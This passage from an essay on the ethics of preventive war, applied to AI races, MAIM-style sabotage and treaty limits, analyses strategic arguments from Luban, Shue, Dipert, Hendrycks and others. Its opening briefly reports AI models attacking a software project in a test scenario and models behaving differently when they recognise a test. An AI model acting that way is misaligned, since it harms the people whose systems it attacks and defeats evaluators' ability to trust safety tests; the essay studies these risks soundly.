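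So a model can give the right moral answer and still act badly. That weakens Thorstad's example but doesn't supply the missing premise, since attacking one software project is very far from trying to take over the world.

People who study AI could also repeat the mistake over the aluminium tubes. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Someone who fears AI could treat their better behaviour as concealment, just as the analysts treated Iraq's explanation as a cover story. If both good and bad behaviour count as evidence of danger, no test can count in a model's favour. The suspicion may still be justified, because developers have found models that behave differently when they identify a situation as a test. But anyone who holds it should say in advance what evidence would reduce it.

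Developers can make the opposite mistake by treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. In July 2026, the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A risk that is low because of limited capability may rise as the models improve.

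### How certain the three threats are

Another serious pandemic is close to certain over a century, an estimate based on hundreds of past epidemics. The chance of a pandemic that kills everyone is harder to estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens was about a hundred times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for extinction from AI. Someone who dismisses extinction from AI because forecasts of it disagree therefore has at least as much reason to dismiss extinction from a pandemic, and can't use that pandemic risk as a reason to build AI.

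Great-power war falls in between. It has happened often enough to take seriously, and the weapons that could make it catastrophic already exist. But there have been few such wars, and forecasters know little about who would fight or when. The Iraq and Iran cases suggest that governments often can't judge even one adversary's weapons and intentions a few years ahead.

AI catastrophe is the least certain of the three threats. It has no precedent, and informed people's estimates of its probability range from about one in a thousand to one in five or more. It is also the only one whose cause people are building on purpose. AI developers can test each system before they build a stronger one, whereas nobody can examine a virus that does not exist yet, and a rival government can keep inspectors out of its laboratories. Developers can also stop if the results are bad, unless competition pushes them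 to continue.

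## What happens if every state and company may reason this way

Any argument that lets one government strike early, or one company take a risk with AI, also lets its rivals do the same. Suppose India is allowed to bomb a Pakistani weapons site because Pakistan might attack in ten years. Pakistan then has good reason to fear an Indian raid, which gives it a defensive reason to strike first. Both governments could apply the expected-harm test honestly and still end up in a war neither wanted.

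### Luban's case against a general permission

David Luban would allow preventive force against some rogue states, but he rejected a general permission for preventive war. He thinks the rule against striking first matters because it prevents wars, not because it protects sovereignty, so anyone who wants to loosen it must ask how many more wars would follow. The decision to start a preventive war depends on a calculation of risk whose result a rival can't predict. A general permission therefore makes rival states threats to each other, and then allows each to attack because the other has become a threat.

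The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem during the Cold War as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that it is more serious than Luban allows. When states rarely strike first, some still attack out of hatred or ambition, but a government has little reason to fear being struck first if it waits. Its rivals can see that it will probably wait, so they can wait too. Once preventive war becomes acceptable, each side's fear gives the other a better reason to attack.

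A simple calculation shows how small a change could start this process. Suppose that 5 per cent of governments would attack a rival whatever it did. Each of the others would strike first only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above some threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 60 per cent. Since the chance is only 5 per cent, none of them strikes. Now suppose that a general permission makes striking first more respectable and lowers every threshold by 10 percentage points. A tenth of the cautious governments now have a threshold below 5 per cent, so they would strike too, and the chance of an attack rises to about 15 per cent. As more governments react to the higher risk, the chance rises to 33 per cent, then 67 per cent, and then certainty, even though the share that would attack regardless is still 5 per cent.

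Real governments don't react so mechanically, and nuclear weapons make most of them very reluctant to strike first. But the example shows why counting the lives that one preventive war would save isn't enough, since permitting such wars may change how everyone else behaves.

Shue makes an exception for attackers he calls predatory, who are determined to attack whatever their target does, so threatening them can't give them a new reason to attack. He had certain terrorists in mind, and thought the Taliban government had also qualified because it had helped in an attack on the United States. He knew of no evidence that Iraq under Saddam Hussein, or the governments of Iran and North Korea at the time, were unconditionally committed to attacking the United States. This exception is narrower than Luban's, because a state can have a violent ideology and a record of aggression and still leave alone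 any country strong enough to hit back.

Even a justified threat can backfire if other governments think it may apply to them. A vague threat of retaliation can help a state, because its enemies will avoid anything that might trigger it. But a vague threat of preventive attack frightens governments that had no plans to attack, and gives them a reason to start planning. Shue's example is the American official John Bolton, who defended the invasion of Iraq partly on the ground that Saddam had kept "a coterie" of scientists capable of building nuclear weapons. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ such people.

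### Dipert's simulations

The philosopher Randall Dipert doubted that a general permission would cause more wars and tried to test the claim. *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (Dipert, 2006) describes computer simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or, in Dipert's version, to attack. In any one round a player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. One successful strategy is tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

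Dipert compared two main types of player:

- The tit-for-tat player usually copied its opponent, but attacked without provocation between 1 and 15 per cent of the time. After an attack of its own, it stopped fighting unilaterally between 5 and 15 per cent of the time.
- The preventive player was similar, except that when its opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, it struck first between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. It also made mistaken preventive attacks, at rates between 1 and 20 per cent, on opponents that were not going to attack.

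Dipert ran dozens of variants for thousands of rounds and recorded the total destruction and which player came out ahead. The preventive players often did better than tit for tat, because they weakened the other side's attacks or forced it to stop fighting. With some settings, total destruction was also lower than with any similar retaliatory strategy. But if much more than about 10 per cent of preventive attacks were mistaken, total destruction rose, even when one player kept its advantage. Dipert therefore suggests that a government should be right about 90 per cent of the time before it adopts a policy of preventive war.

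He warns that the 10 per cent limit depends heavily on the values he gave to war and peace, and that a simulation can't prove that a policy would work in reality. A bigger problem is that he set the rate of mistakes in advance. Luban and Shue expect this rate to rise as frightened governments begin to see attacks that aren't coming. That rise is their main worry, and the simulations leave it out. The preventive player also gets its information one or two moves ahead, whereas a government may be guessing about the next ten years.

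Taken at face value, the result still rules out attacking whenever there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, because almost all of those wars would be mistakes.

Dipert suggests that a government can check its judgement by trying to persuade friendly countries that have their own intelligence services. If many remain unconvinced, its evidence is probably too weak. The idea is sensible, but his own example counts against it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, France and Germany were opposed while Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland gave their support, which he thought was probably enough to pass the test. Iraq turned out not to have the suspected weapons. Governments that share intelligence can also share its mistakes, and a government that is free to choose which friendly countries to count will usually find some that support it.

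Dipert also opposes a public promise never to strike first, because enemies that no threat of retaliation can deter would use the time to arm. But he adds in a note that if every serious enemy could be deterred, states should make that promise. He and Shue both think the answer depends on whether the enemy responds to what others do, so they agree more than they seem to. But Dipert would leave the conditions for a preventive war unstated, so that an enemy can't arm right up to the limit, while Shue thinks unstated conditions create new enemies. Shue's worry seems more important if most governments are not predatory.

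### Preventive force under supervision

In 2004 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed allowing preventive force but not letting any single government decide to use it. A state that wanted to use it would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree beforehand to an impartial inquiry after the war. If the inquiry found that the case for war had been false, the state would face penalties. Council members who had blocked a well-founded request would also be held accountable. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

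*What's Wrong with Preventive War?* (2005) also holds that preventive war can be morally justified, but it reserves the decision for the Security Council. The right would return to individual states only if the Council proved wholly ineffective, which the essay says had not happened. The recent attacks on Iran make this position harder to maintain, because the Council neither authorised nor stopped them.

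Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would correct two faults of ordinary preventive wars. Someone other than the frightened government would examine the evidence, and leaders would know they might be penalized for exaggerating it. The scheme would also make a preventive attack less alarming to third countries, because they would have some warning and a chance to object.

Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, doubts that such safeguards are enough. He describes three ways in which one preventive war makes others more likely:

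- It sets a precedent, so the next state to attack expects less condemnation.
- It gives aggressors a pretext, since they can point to the earlier war as an excuse.
- It weakens deterrence, because a state has less reason to hold back if holding back no longer keeps it safe.

When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he invoked Article 51 and complained at length about the Western wars in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria. His speech fits what Lee says about pretexts, though Russia might well have invaded anyway.

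Lee thinks that rules against war work best when they draw a bright line. Anyone can see whether a state has used force first, but deciding whether it has met a list of conditions for preventive force takes judgement, and governments judge in their own favour. Procedures can reduce this bias but not remove it. He also argues that a state has a right not to be attacked before it has taken some step towards aggression, and that an institution's approval doesn't remove this right. Permitting preventive force under supervision would therefore have to do a great deal of good to be justified, as in a supreme emergency, and Lee sees no good evidence that it would.

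His argument about rights is the stronger of the two. A panel of honest judges may estimate the chance of an attack better than one government can, but it can't make conscripts liable for plans they know nothing about. The argument about bright lines is weaker, because states already disagree about who used force first, as the competing accounts of the conflict between Israel and Iran show. The proposal should also be compared with what governments do now. If they are going to start preventive wars without permission, a procedure that stopped even half of those wars would save many lives.

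Wars are public, and so are decisions to build very powerful AI systems, so a government or company has to count imitation by others among the consequences of its actions. A defender of a particular war could also object that its justification shouldn't depend on how badly others might imitate it. If a strike would save a million lives, it seems odd to forbid it because another government may later use it as an excuse. But that objection works only for an act that nobody else will hear about.

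### Racing to build AI first

If one developer may accept AI risk to forestall a rival, the rival may do the same. Suppose two governments each think that if they hold back, the other has a 30 per cent chance of dominating them, which they consider as bad as losing control of an AI. A hurried AI project carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, so each government decides to build. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one project gets out of control is 19 per cent, and one of the countries will still finish second. With five such projects, the chance rises to 41 per cent.

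In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang compare a race of this kind to "global Russian roulette". They contrast it with the caution of the physicist Arthur Compton. When J. Robert Oppenheimer asked him what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, Compton said three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

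Companies can reason about each other in the same way. A developer that considers itself careful may hurry to beat competitors it considers careless, but they probably consider themselves careful too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, the least cautious one decides whether it happens. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 65 per cent.

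Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to build superintelligence before China. His answer to this problem was that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This could work if the lead is large and the leader actually slows down. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that the American government would prioritize safety once it was ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration would prioritize safety.

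Whether racing makes sense depends partly on what the rival would do if one held back. If China would build superintelligence as fast as possible whatever the United States did, American restraint might achieve little. China would then resemble Shue's predatory attackers, at least in not responding to restraint. But Rendall and colleagues do not think China's public statements and conduct clearly show that it is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race.

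This evidence is limited because a secret Chinese project would leave few public traces. But the main worry in the paper still applies. If American leaders keep announcing a race, China may conclude that it has to join one, and their prediction would then come true because they made it.

### Sabotage as self-defence

A state that fears a rival's AI can build its own, but it can also try to stop the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers would do this because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. A rival that kept control might gain weapons that made even nuclear deterrence useless, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. They conclude that any state that sought dominance through AI should expect others to sabotage its project.

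"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. The paper argues that MAIM already exists to some extent, because present AI projects are hard to protect. It recommends that governments make the standoff more stable by explaining which projects they would consider intolerable, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. The standoff is supposed to buy time for better agreements rather than last for decades.

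Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at the American think tank RAND, criticised the MAIM proposal soon after it appeared, calling its threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one behaving coercively, and that its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They describe MAIM as a form of preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

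By the usual definitions, this is prevention. A country that trains a powerful AI system hasn't attacked anyone and may never do so. Most governments and companies that build AI also have peaceful reasons for it, so Ferzan would find no act of aggression to answer, and the case would fail Schmitt's test because the country has not committed itself to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do. They may be right, but the research would still not be an attack, even if governments came to fear it more.

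The argument from loss of control is better. If a government is about to start a process that has a high chance of killing everyone, it is endangering other countries now, by its own act, whatever it intends. That is closer to playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person than to buying a weapon. Another country might have a good case for stopping it, especially if the danger was near and talks had failed. But that country would need strong evidence that the risk was high, which is hard to get while informed people disagree widely about AI risk. It would also be in a weak position to complain if it was running a similar project.

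### Why the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak

Much of the criticism concerns whether MAIM would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. A government may not know how advanced a rival's project is, or whether sabotage would stop it for long. The threat of sabotage may not be credible either. In 2018 the United States said it might answer some very damaging non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese government might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

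Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics have taken the comparison with nuclear deterrence too literally. Sabotage stops a project even if no one can tell who was responsible, so MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They also propose a clear line at the point where AI systems do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that the step from there to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

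Even if they are right about the speed, the line may be hard to see. People are handing over AI research to AI systems gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the important role of coding agents may already be an early stage of this. A government could keep one human supervisor in the loop and say it had not crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can deter without being precise, and that ambiguity can even be useful. Shue's argument about vagueness applies here. A rival facing a vague threat of retaliation can stay safe by not attacking, but a rival facing a vague threat to stop AI projects can't be sure that its ordinary research is safe. It may hide its work, protect it more heavily or plan to strike first, and the other side would see any of these as evidence of a bid for dominance.

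The strikes on Iran are also a discouraging precedent, because they led Iran to shut out inspectors. MAIM depends on governments being able to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, so sabotage could destroy the openness that governments need to use it sparingly.

Rehman and colleagues raise a problem that is harder to answer. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose if the sabotage went ahead, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still slow the project and push developers towards less dangerous methods, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. The last point is doubtful, since a state that was merely afraid of sabotage would also ignore the warnings and protect its project.

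Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments might sabotage each other's projects even if nobody had written about MAIM, and a little agreement about what they would tolerate is probably safer than none. This is a better argument for talks and inspections than for calling sabotage self-defence, which would make sabotage easier to justify.

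### Whether an AI race makes preventive attack likely

Some states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this will happen over AI. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. And both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so it's hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. For this last point they cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI.

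In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, a country that came second in the AGI race could still deter an attack, and would have less reason to start a war to avoid coming second.

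But these reasons could weaken as AI improves. Leaders who now dismiss superintelligence might stop if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely then. They compare this situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. A government that wrongly believes its nuclear forces will soon be useless may act just as rashly as one that is right.

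A race could also lead to war without a deliberate preventive attack. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments might each expect to win the same war. Some governments might hand more nuclear decisions to machines to react faster. The United States and China already risk a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on war is very hard to predict, and mention possible benefits such as better monitoring of arms control agreements.

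Anyone who argues for building AI to prevent wars has to count the wars that building it might cause. Suppose the risk of a great-power war is 0.5 per cent a year, and a ten-year race to build AI doubles it. The race then adds about 5 percentage points of risk in total. If the resulting AI halves the original risk, it removes a quarter of a percentage point a year, so it would take about 20 years to offset the risk added by the race. Different assumptions would give a different answer, and a peaceful, cooperative project might not add this risk at all. That is a reason to avoid racing, but many people who defend building AI for the sake of peace also defend racing.

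Some researchers would rather make it less frightening to come second in AI development, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to deter conflict over AI without holding back its own progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. But resilience would offer little protection against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

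### Agreed limits

Governments and companies could also agree on limits, so that no one has to accept a danger just because others might. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, published a draft treaty to set such limits. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system. Members would track advanced chips, restrict some kinds of research and accept inspections.

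Lee's preference for bright lines supports a limit on computation, since a number is easier to check than a government's intentions. But the limit works only if computation is a good measure of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the computation used to train a model has so far predicted its performance on standard tests very well. However, Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so a fixed limit would gradually stop working. This is presumably why the draft treaty also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

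Other proposals would put advanced AI under an international body. This body could be an agency that regulates superintelligence, as OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, or a single project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. Rendall and colleagues compare the single project to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. They expect such schemes for AI to meet some of the same obstacles.

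Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary limits would hold. Armed forces want many of the abilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without good verification each side would suspect the other of cheating. They think a treaty needs a threat of force behind it, and the draft treaty includes one. As a last resort, its members could take "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that had never joined. The draft presents this as an extension of the right of self-defence.

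That brings back preventive force, but sometimes with a better justification. A country that accepts a limit and secretly breaks it wrongs the other members, and McMahan would say that such an earlier offence can help to make those responsible liable. Inspectors could also confirm the breach before anyone acted. A country that never signed has broken no promise, so an attack on it would need the same evidence and lesser-evil justification as any other preventive attack. Members would also need an impartial way to decide when someone had broken the limit, which is the part of Buchanan and Keohane's proposal most useful for AI.

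No such agreement exists between governments, and a company can't create one alone, but some steps don't depend on one. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy to lose control of them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share their findings on AI safety for the same reason. Some of those findings might also help a rival build more capable systems, so governments would have to choose what to release. But a country that makes its rival's AI safer also protects its own people, and gives the rival no new reason to race or strike first.
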